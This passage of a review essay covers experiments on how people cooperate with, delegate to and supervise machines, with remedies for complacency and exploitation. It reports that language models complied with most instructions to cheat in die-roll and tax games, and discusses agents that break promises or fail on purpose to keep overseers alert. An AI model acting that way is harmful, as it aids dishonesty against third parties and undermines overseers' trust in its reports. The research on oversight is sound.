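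The others' choices left them with less money or fewer raffle tickets, though they may have looked greedy. The study attributes part of the failure to difficulty learning how the pool and the partners worked, so a player who takes too much may not realise how quickly the pool will shrink.

Partners that react to a person may even make the shared pool harder to understand. In *Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources* (2026), 320 people harvested alongside three computer partners and then managed a pool alone. Those whose partners had always harvested sustainably, or always unsustainably, did better alone than people with no experience, but those whose partners had cooperated conditionally did not. People who had practised alone did best of all. Perhaps a person can't easily tell how much of a decline she caused directly when her partners change their harvest in response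 to hers.

All the partners in both studies were programs, so neither can show whether people take more from a pool when they share it with machines than when they share it with people. *Serotonin and Social Norms* (2014) came close to a suitable design. A computer controlled how much the other players harvested, but participants believed that the people playing alongside them were making those choices. Telling half the participants the truth would have tested for a machine penalty, but the study had a different purpose. (In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), an AI allocates the pool to people instead of competing with them for it.)

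Even a proper comparison of harvests would not quite measure hoarding, because a player can use all the points she takes from a pool as income. The hospital simulation is better suited to measuring it, because a nurse can sit idle. But Chiou never told any participants that the neighbour was human, so we can't tell from the simulation whether they would have lent more to a person.

### The two people who gave nothing

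Two participants in Chiou's follow-up gave the agent no staff in either trial, the clearest cases of withholding in these experiments. Chiou excluded them because their data would have skewed the analysis, and recruited replacements to reach 50. This weakens Chiou's conclusion that participants did not keep all the staff for themselves, since the analysis left out the only two who did. They made up about 4% of the 52 people tested, but with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

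Neither of them was clearly being selfish. The researcher had watched every participant try out each function beforehand, so both knew how to send staff. They scored fairly high on a questionnaire about trusting others and understood that the two hospitals depended on each other. Afterwards, both acknowledged that they had given less than the agent had. One said that the agent's hospital had been busy and that they should have helped it more. The other said, "I was going so fast I forgot the other agent."

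## Cooperation between people whose decisions are assisted or delegated

Just as the participant who forgot to send staff neglected a program, people can neglect each other when a machine handles a situation they would otherwise have had to deal with together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have to settle who gives way, but they no longer need to if their cars steer around obstacles automatically.

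Playing against a bot may also change how people treat the next person they play. In the experiments that follow, the partners are people instead of bots, and a machine helps them, acts for them or may be advising them.

### Two cars on one road

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people drive toy-sized robot cars over the internet. Each driver watched the road through a camera on the car. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single lane. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but doing so cut her car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds. The payment for a round started at $1.50 and fell steadily to nothing over 30 seconds, and drivers who crashed earned nothing.

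This is a version of Chicken. If *b* is what a driver earns from an unobstructed run and *c* is the cost of swerving, her payoffs are:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes straight | 0 | *b* |
| Driver swerves | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is 4. Two drivers who both swerve every time earn 6 each per round, while two who take turns swerving average 8 each, earning 6 when they swerve and 10 when they don't. But one of them has to swerve first, without knowing whether the other will swerve in the next round.

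All the cars gave a warning when they came close to an obstacle. Some also had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. A fourth group had both. In the main experiment, half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Both drivers in a pair always had the same equipment and knew it.

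| Share of rounds in which pairs took turns | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Braking and steering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, but had no significant effect on turn-taking. Automatic steering cut that share to 4.7% and also reduced crashes, which had ended about one round in ten under manual driving. Each figure comes from only 15 pairs, so a single pair that took turns in all ten rounds would add nearly seven percentage points to a figure in the table. But the contrast between braking and steering is too large to be explained by one or two unusual pairs.

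### Why braking helped and steering did not

Giving way only works if the other driver notices in time to drive on. Shirado and colleagues found that this was more likely when a driver approached slowly and swerved early. Automatic braking slowed the cars and left the choice to the drivers, so they had time to give way. With automatic steering, drivers sped up, and on about 96% of occasions they had not swerved by the time the warning came. If one driver swerved slightly before the other, it was usually too late for the other to benefit. Messages were also less useful with automatic steering. Drivers sent at least one 15% of the time, compared with 42% under manual driving, and the cars often passed each other before a message arrived.

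Steering also changed the payoffs by replacing the zero in the first table with *b* − *c\**, where *c\** is the cost of an automatic swerve. If *c\** is no greater than *c*, going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does. Shirado and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, but two defectors in that game do worse than two cooperators, whereas two drivers who go straight here do at least as well as two who swerve. Only taking turns can be better than both going straight, and only if *c\** is more than half of *c*. In the example, taking turns gives each driver 8, while both going straight gives each driver 7 if an automatic swerve costs 3 and 9 if it costs 1.

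In the experiment, drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs who took turns. When messages were available, they averaged 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers. Going straight therefore didn't harm the joint result, so it doesn't count as self-interested behaviour. Shirado and colleagues classify 79% of behaviour with automatic steering as purely self-interested, compared with 14% with manual driving. But their measure doesn't count the car's swerves as the driver's, so people who left the swerving to the car were likely to score as self-interested.

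Reciprocity disappeared, and people seem to value it for its own sake. Drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, whereas earning more increased only their satisfaction with themselves.

Shirado and colleagues used cars with both systems to test whether payoffs alone explain the loss. In these cars an automatic swerve cost more than a manual one, so taking turns was again the most profitable arrangement. Without messages, drivers gave way about as often as they did with braking alone, but they rarely took turns, and messages didn't help. The researchers suggest that automatic steering also weakens people's sense that they have a problem to solve together. That may be right, but the incentive to swerve was also weaker than in manual driving. If an automatic swerve costs 6, a driver who meets someone going straight gains only 2 by swerving herself, compared with 6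 in a car without the system, where the alternative is a crash.

In a supplementary experiment with 60 people, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off after the fifth round. Drivers who gained it soon stopped giving way, while those who lost it did not give way significantly more than if they had kept it. This suggests that the effect persists after automatic steering is switched off, but the evidence comes from 15 pairs over five rounds. These drivers had also had no earlier rounds in which to learn to take turns, which may explain why they did not give way.

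Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, tested whether cooperation depends on how real the other party seems. They had 240 people drive either robot cars or virtual ones. When people steered manually, messages raised turn-taking from 4.7% to 24.7% of rounds with the robot cars, but only from 15.3% to 17.3% with the virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting. A more realistic encounter seems to help people cooperate only when they still have something to negotiate.

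### Bargaining through a delegate

Taking people out of an exchange can also improve the result. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves for the player. Players chose each turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether the others had.

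Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54% for people without AI in an earlier study. The advisor and the coach made no detectable difference, although the same model powered all three. The evidence for the delegate is only suggestive, because the *p*-value rose from 0.03 to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons, and the people without AI were not part of the same randomised experiment.

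Zhu and colleagues think that people with an advisor lost some of its benefit by changing or ignoring its offers and making cautious trades instead, such as swapping one chip for one. Such trades miss possible gains, though they may seem fair. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice. Still, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor if they played again, compared with 19% for the delegate.

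Trading differs from driving because a trade still needs somebody to accept it, whereas automatic steering removed the need for the other driver's consent. A delegate that offers the other players nothing gets no trade, so the exchange remains mutual even when a machine conducts one side of it.

### Suspecting that others use AI

People may treat each other differently just because they think a machine is involved. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested this at the University of Bonn with participants who were not allowed to use AI. They told 81 of them that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and 80 others that some group members might be using it.

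Everyone played one round of a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each person divides 20 hours between a private project and a joint one:

payoff = 20 − own hours on the joint project + 1.6 × the smallest number of hours anyone gives it

If all four give 20 hours, each earns 32. If one gives only 10, she earns 26 and the others earn 16, so working hard makes sense only for someone who expects everyone else to do the same. Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that the possibility of AI use would lower contributions in the first game but raise effort in the second, because AI could help people see that everyone earns more when all work hard.

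| Average | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Tokens expected from each of the others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Tokens that others were thought to consider appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Hours given to the joint project | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Hours expected from the others | 11.38 | 9.41 |

Contributions fell by 22% and effort by 18%. The paper gives these differences as 29% and 21% because it calculates them as percentages of the lower averages. Neither result is very secure, since a two-sided *t*-test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for contributions and about 0.05 for effort, and the fall in effort went against the prediction.

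In the public goods game, people expected others who might be using AI to contribute almost as much, so fear of free riders doesn't explain much of the drop in contributions. But they thought these others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate, and they felt less close to them. This resembles the weaker norms people seem to apply to machines, except that every player here was human. In the weakest-link game, people also expected less effort from others, which is a good reason to make less effort themselves.

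Resentment is another possible explanation. People in the second group were told that they could not use AI but that others might be allowed to, and some may have given less because they resented this. A group in which everyone may use AI would help separate the effects of resentment from those of suspicion. The experiment included participants who were allowed to use AI, but they were also told that the rule was not the same for everyone.

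Other studies give less reason to worry that suspicion alone reduces cooperation. When Dvorak and colleagues left players unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, the players behaved much as they did towards a person. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave only one of two players an AI assistant. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's summary, the players without an assistant saw their partners as more competitive and less warm, but cooperation did not change significantly.

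### Deciding in advance

The Brussels experiment on the collective-risk dilemma suggested that programming an agent may help people cooperate by committing them to a plan. In a 2025 experiment, Terrucha and colleagues tested this with 460 people in groups of four. Each player started with 40 units, and each group had ten rounds to contribute a total of 80. A group that fell short had a 50% chance of losing everything it had left. A player would therefore end up with 20 units on average whether everyone contributed a fair share or nobody contributed anything, so a group could reasonably decide not to try.

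Some participants played for themselves. The others filled in a table that set what an agent would give in the first round and how it would respond to the average contribution of the other group members. They could also choose a total at which the agent would switch to a second set of responses. After the game, everyone learned that they would play again with the same group, and the delegators could reprogram their agents.

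When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, groups of delegators contributed more than groups that played for themselves. The delegating groups collected an average of 92 units in the first game and 80 in the second, but were no more likely to reach the target. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, delegators did not contribute significantly more, and only about half of their groups reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups that played for themselves. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups (59%) reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves (84%).

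Terrucha and colleagues blame a lack of precision. If one group collects 70 units and another collects 90, they hit the target on average, but the group with 70 fails. A person who sees that the group is 4 units short in the last round can make up the difference. The agents could respond to the others' contributions and to the total, but not to the number of rounds left, and nobody could correct them during the game.

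Delegators whose group had missed the target in the first game gave more in the second, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves collected less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance are calmer. Delegators could also see how the others had programmed their agents, and most agents responded to what other players gave, so a low contribution may have looked like a miscalculation rather than a betrayal. However, only seven of the groups that played for themselves failed the first game, which is too few to show that such groups usually give up.

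### How explicit the instruction has to be

Handing over a decision in advance can also make it easier to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people one cent for each point on the die rolls they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person could expect 35 cents, while someone who reported nothing but sixes would get 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left this to a machine, using one of three interfaces:

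| Who reports | What the person does | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Reports each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | Writes down what to report for each of the six outcomes | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Machine given a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The rates were almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever interface they had.

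Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine, whereas writing a rule to report a six when the die shows a two makes them spell out the lie. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, adding that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

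The interfaces differ in more than how explicit they are, so the 15% honesty rate with the dial may partly reflect how many compromises its seven settings offered. If only the accuracy end counted as honest, people who set the dial at random would be honest about 14% of the time. But the main result also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls themselves. The drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not predicted, is harder to explain, because writing rules is as explicit as lying in person. Something about handing over the job seems to make cheating easier even when the instruction is explicit.

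The rule-writers, like the delegators in the collective-risk game, stated in advance exactly what should happen in each case. The difference may be that a player in a group game can be provoked, and committing in advance stops her from punishing the others after a disappointing round. Nobody provokes a person reporting die rolls, so committing in advance doesn't protect her in this way.

People did not clearly ask for more dishonesty when delegating to a machine than when delegating to a person. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, with no detectable difference between human and machine agents. In a tax game, where 35% of declared income went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. That difference is statistically significant but small, and the choice of interface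 had a much larger effect.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, so current ones may refuse more or less often.

Someone who wants to cheat through another person risks a refusal, and a compliant machine removes that risk. It is unclear whether the risk keeps people honest. In the die-roll game, people requested about as much dishonesty from human agents as from machines, but they wrote their instructions before any agent could refuse. People who had already been refused might request less.

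## What keeps people attentive and cooperative

Complacency and self-interest need different remedies. People whose attention has lapsed need to see failures, or at least expect them, while those taking advantage of a machine already see the situation clearly and need a reason to behave differently. A machine's refusals may discourage someone from asking it to cheat, for example, but they wouldn't help an inspector who looks straight at a cracked capacitor without noticing it. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for the two problems separately, in experiments that lasted a few hours at most.

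### Warnings

The easiest remedy for inattention is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their other instruments were always right.

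The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students with only the instruments missed 0.18. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Excessive trust doesn't explain this. The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underrated it and still let it do their looking for them, so making people more suspicious of a machine may not make them check it. (Removing the aid would not have helped either, because students who had it responded correctly to more events overall.)

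### Training with real failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared hearing about an automated aid's failures with experiencing them. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check tank levels and gas flows themselves, but they had to click to see each reading, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

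All the students were told that the aid might fail. During training, the aid also missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter gave that half feedback on what they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It reported the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
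|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so one person shifts a percentage by about nine points, but the difference at the first missed alarm is too large to put down to chance. The trained students also kept checking more throughout the nine faults that the aid reported correctly. The other students had caught up by the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore mattered most for the first real failure, which could be catastrophic on a spacecraft.

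*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also found that failures affect people more strongly than reliable performance does. The effect of a failure may wear off sooner with AI agents, since programmers who had just seen one seemed to relax after a single correct task.

Training with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of all the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with wrong diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely when no alarm was showing. People seem to learn which part of a machine is unreliable and keep relying on the rest.

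A trainer therefore has to demonstrate every important kind of failure. That is feasible for an alarm system that can miss a fault or misdiagnose it, but a coding agent can go wrong in far more ways than a trainer could demonstrate. The training also can't help people who check the readings but don't understand them. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to disprove it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. That conclusion fits the results for the 14th fault but is too pessimistic for the 10th.

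In *Looks Fine to Me*, the closest test with AI agents, programmers fixed many more silent defects after they had seen their first results. Feedback like this is easy to give when an experimenter has planted the defects, but in ordinary work somebody has to find them first.

### Handing the task back

Another way to keep people familiar with a task is to make them do it occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation much like the 1993 one. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the monitoring from the software for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring the software poorly did so.

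Both methods improved monitoring of the software. The experiment could measure the benefit for only 40 minutes after the task went back to the software, so its results don't establish how often a person would need another turn at the task.

Returning a task to people can increase the number of missed faults, depending on how well they do it. At the detection rates from the 1993 simulation, people would miss four or five faults in ten minutes of manual work, while the better software alone would miss two. Returning the task only to inattentive people reduces the number of extra misses, but the employer then has to know who is inattentive.

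Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who oversee AI agents, with regular exercises without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. They base these proposals on older research and report no trial with agents. A developer would probably need hours rather than minutes, because she can't learn much about a program by writing code for ten minutes. But she would also practise the skills she needs to judge an agent's code, which she doesn't do when she reads permission prompts.

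### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Someone who misses one could get a break, a different task or more training. She would also find out about her misses, which often doesn't happen in ordinary work.

Planted errors can also make checking worth more to a supervisor. Take the one who pays 2 for a check that is worth 4 to the group but only 0.4 to her. Suppose her employer plants an error in one output in 50 and pays her a bonus of 100 for each one she catches. If she catches 80% of them, each check earns her an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 more, for a total of 2, which just covers her cost. But if the machine fails only once in 500 times, a larger bonus could lead her to make checks that cost more than the losses they prevent.

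It takes many planted errors to tell whether a particular person is attentive. If she catches eight out of ten, the share she would catch in the long run could be from about 44% to 97%. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, she would have to check about 500 outputs to encounter ten. People may also learn to recognise planted errors and look for little else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and warn that employers could use the records to judge workers' performance.

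Planted errors must also do no harm if the reviewer misses them. Anthropic ensured this in its tester experiment by changing only the text of a permission prompt. When defects are planted in finished code, someone has to track them all and remove any the reviewer missed.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to look for evidence before making it. Wilkins cites 2000 research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountable people made fewer errors when supervising automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable.

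In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying, so the experiment may have added little accountability. In a later analysis, the pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more careful, but they may have been so for other reasons too.

Announcing that people will be held accountable is easy, but somebody then has to conduct the interviews and understand the work well enough to ask useful questions. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts once people find out that the interviews are short or rare.

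### Pausing before approval

An interface can also slow people down. Mitchell and colleagues list methods such as asking a person to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, and asking her at high-stakes moments what evidence would change her mind. They do not report how many errors these methods prevent with AI agents. They mention early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users might switch the pauses off, as many already do with permission prompts.

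If a developer sees 200 prompts a day, a ten-second pause before each takes 33 minutes, while pausing before only five takes less than a minute. Pauses are therefore practical only if something else can pick out the prompts that need them.

A pause may not help people who don't know what to look for, like many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Asking them to name the most likely error before they test the code might help more than making them wait, because it would push them to check for a risk specific to the task.

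### Leaving routine approvals to software

A company can remove most of the prompts instead of helping people read hundreds of them. In Anthropic's tester experiment, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, along with fixed limits on what an agent may do without approval and batch review of related actions.

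An automated check should block clearly dangerous commands itself and leave only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, five of them dangerous, and the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and, say, 2% of the rest. If it passes everything it flags to a person, she sees about 24 prompts instead of 1,000, and nearly one in five is dangerous. She will probably read them more carefully than she would have read the full list. But if she refuses only 60% of the dangerous ones, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment with everyday errands, she and the check together stop 53% of the dangerous commands. The check alone would have stopped 89% by blocking everything it flagged.

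The usual objection is that people who no longer see routine cases will be unprepared for the rare hard one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight matters most in the situations that automation least prepares people for. Bainbridge (1983) explained that when an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already and the normal actions may not work, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

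This is a good argument against handing over all of the work, but a weak one against handing over the approvals. Approving 200 requests to list files does not teach a developer how to recover a deleted database. She would learn more from doing some of the work herself or practising a recovery. If a company removes the approval prompts and uses some of the time saved for such practice, its developers could be better prepared than they are now. If it instead expects them to supervise more agents, Bainbridge's warning applies in full.

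### Rewards and punishments

These methods give people little reason to share with a machine they have decided to exploit, so researchers have borrowed tools that encourage cooperation between people.

In the public goods experiment by Makovi and colleagues, nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four, with contributions multiplied by 1.6. All the players were human. Some groups knew this, while in others each player believed the other three were machines.

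| After each round, players could | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone and punishments alone each increased contributions in both kinds of group, so people still gave less when they thought their partners were machines. When both were available, people who thought their partners were machines gave 1.8 tokens more than when they had only one of the two. People who knew that their partners were human gave one token less, though this difference could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because people gave less to humans.

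There is also stronger evidence that combining rewards and punishments works better than rewards alone than that it works better than punishments alone. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the penalty with punishments alone and the penalty with both.

The players' responses to rewards suggest why combining rewards with punishment might work. When people received two or three rewards from supposed machines, they tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether they would still get the same rewards. This tendency disappeared when punishment was also possible. Punishments were rare, at 2% to 4% of opportunities, so the threat seems to have been enough. Makovi and colleagues found this pattern only after looking at the data and call their explanation exploratory.

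They also told some groups that only one or two of the other players were machines, and these groups contributed as much as all-human ones. Similarly, Mutzner and colleagues found that labelling one player in four as an AI made no detectable difference. Mixed teams may therefore not need the remedy.

To use it with real machines, a company would have to build agents that reward and punish their users, and the users would have to put up with being treated that way.

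### Agents that are fair instead of generous

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* describes an attempt to close the gap by changing only how the machine behaves. In the experiment, 1,152 people played the prisoner's dilemma, either with other people or with AI agents built on language models. They knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, changed partners every round, and exchanged messages twice before each choice.

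The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents looked after their own score, cooperative agents tried to help the person, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint one, with a slight preference for their own.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans. The difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not significant, though people may still cooperate slightly less with fair agents. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with agents that always cooperated, and nearly a full standard deviation less with selfish ones.

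Fear of retaliation can't easily explain this, because nobody met the same partner twice. Fair agents were better than any other partners, including humans, at reaching agreements to cooperate, and people kept these agreements more often than those they made with other agents. Afterwards, the people who had played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from others in their position. Among those who had played with always-cooperative agents, some expected others to return the agent's cooperation and some expected them to exploit it. These expectations predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey, although people may also have assumed that others would act as they had.

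Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This is weak evidence that a machine should break promises to earn respect, because the analysis combines all three personas, which also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated. Testing whether the broken promises themselves helped would require keeping the messages the same and varying only how often the agent kept its word.

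### Telling people that others approve

If people cooperate because they think others do, a designer could encourage cooperation by telling them that others cooperate. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 7,917 people. Some participants could share money with a human or a bot, some could punish those who didn't share, and others decided how much to trust the sharers and punishers.

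People who shared with a bot gained trust from others, but less than people who shared with a human. This gain generally grew when participants learned that most people agreed with the norm of sharing, according to *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023). Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, told Dolan that many people are coming to approve of cooperating with bots without realising how common that opinion is.

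This result is about the reputation of people who share, and it does not show that more people shared. People have a reason to treat a bot well if they know others will trust them more for it, but only when those others are watching. A person who lends a nurse to a scheduling program when no one else can see it gains no reputation by doing so.

The message also has to be true. Most people may approve of cooperating with machines even when most exploit them, as two-thirds of American second players did in the trust game. A designer could then truthfully say that most people approve of cooperating, but saying that most people exploit machines might encourage the rest to do the same.

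### Dividing a common pool

The manager of a shared resource can decide who receives it rather than persuade people to give. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with groups of four players. In each round, an allocator divided some or all of a pool of up to 200 units among the players, who kept what they wanted and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%. If the allocator gave out everything, the players had to return about 71% of it to keep the pool level.

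Simple rules worked badly. When everyone received an equal share, players could keep their units and rely on the others, and only 5% of games lasted 40 rounds with all four still taking part. A proportional rule gave each player a share that matched what she had returned in the previous round. A player who returned nothing therefore had nothing to return in the next round and could never rejoin. No game under this rule ended with all four players still taking part.

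Koster and colleagues then trained an AI allocator on simulated players that imitated human ones, to maximise the total that players kept. With real people, it produced a surplus about 150% greater than the proportional rule did, and divided it more equally. The pool lasted the full 40 rounds in 65% of games, more than half of them with all four players still taking part. When a player gave nothing back, the AI typically cut her off for one to five rounds and then made her a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full.

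From this, the researchers derived a rule that they could explain:

player's share = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × proportional share, where *w* = (pool / 200)²²

*w* is about 0.32 with 190 units in the pool, 0.10 with 180, and almost zero with 100. Until the pool is nearly full, the allocator therefore rewards people who give back. It then includes the others again and gives them enough to start over.

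The simple rule did as well as the original AI. A retrained AI earned players a somewhat larger surplus but divided it less equally, and players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, thought it encouraged cooperation more, and were more eager to play with it again. In a system that depends on people's willingness to take part, this preference may justify accepting a slightly smaller surplus.

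When another 80 groups played three games in a row, the surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained AI and shrank under the proportional rule. By contrast, the persuasive assistants in the experiment by Møller and colleagues lost their effect after a few rounds. An allocator changes what selfish behaviour earns, so people who learn how it works have more reason to cooperate. But it needs control over the whole pool, which an agent that only works next to a person doesn't have.

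### Whether one design can do both

Inattention and self-interest need different remedies. The threat of punishment would not have led the participant who forgot that the other hospital existed to lend it more staff, because she wasn't thinking about the punishment. A clearer display would not have changed the mind of a player who kept 100 points on purpose. The two problems may still share a source, because a machine that always succeeds or always gives doesn't change its behaviour when the person stops checking or giving.

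There is fairly good evidence that people pay less attention to software that succeeds dependably. People with other work to do missed more failures when the software's reliability was constant than when it varied. The evidence is mixed on whether people cooperate less with generous agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated less with always-cooperative agents than with humans. But hospital schedulers lent more readily to the agent that lent more readily to them, and people did not give less to a common fund when a bot gave everything to it.

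A simulation by Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, helps to explain the difference. Agents that always contributed had no effect on how much the simulated players cooperated. When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. Only agents that copied a player made contributing pay, provided that

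multiplier ≥ group size / (1 + share of partners who copy × number of partners)

In a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player who contributes breaks even only if half of her partners, on average, copy her. Unconditional generosity therefore gives a selfish person no reason to change, though it doesn't necessarily make anyone more selfish.

A partner that responds to refusals can give people a reason to cooperate, but the same idea is dangerous in a machine that someone supervises. Software that fails on purpose to keep its supervisor attentive causes real failures, and an agent that breaks promises gives the supervisor less reason to believe its reports. Planted errors are a safer source of variety because the work itself stays reliable. A scheduling program could therefore lend nurses on terms that depend on what it gets back, and forgive a refusal after a short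 time. It would still draft every staffing plan as well as it can, while someone else occasionally plants a harmless error in one.

Accountability is the one remedy researchers have tried against both problems. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a 16-minute version of the hospital simulation with an agent that shared roughly as they did. Half expected an expert to interview them about their strategy afterwards, and the others believed a broken hard drive had prevented any data collection. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the study as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*.

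| Average | Expected an interview | Believed nobody was recording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the person | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

People who expected an interview lent about 50% more staff and treated three fewer patients of their own, while the agent treated nearly five more. The difference in total patients treated could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about ordinary work, where people usually assume that somebody could look at the records. Believing that nobody was recording may have made one group less generous, rather than the interview making the other group more generous.

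The interview seems to have changed whom people helped more than how well the two hospitals worked together. A scheduler who expects questions about sharing may lend a nurse because a loan is easy to defend, even when her own patients need the nurse more. A supervisor who expects questions about errors may overrule a machine that was right, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did without that pressure. If an interviewer asked why each loan or correction was worth making, people would have less to gain from making one just to look good.
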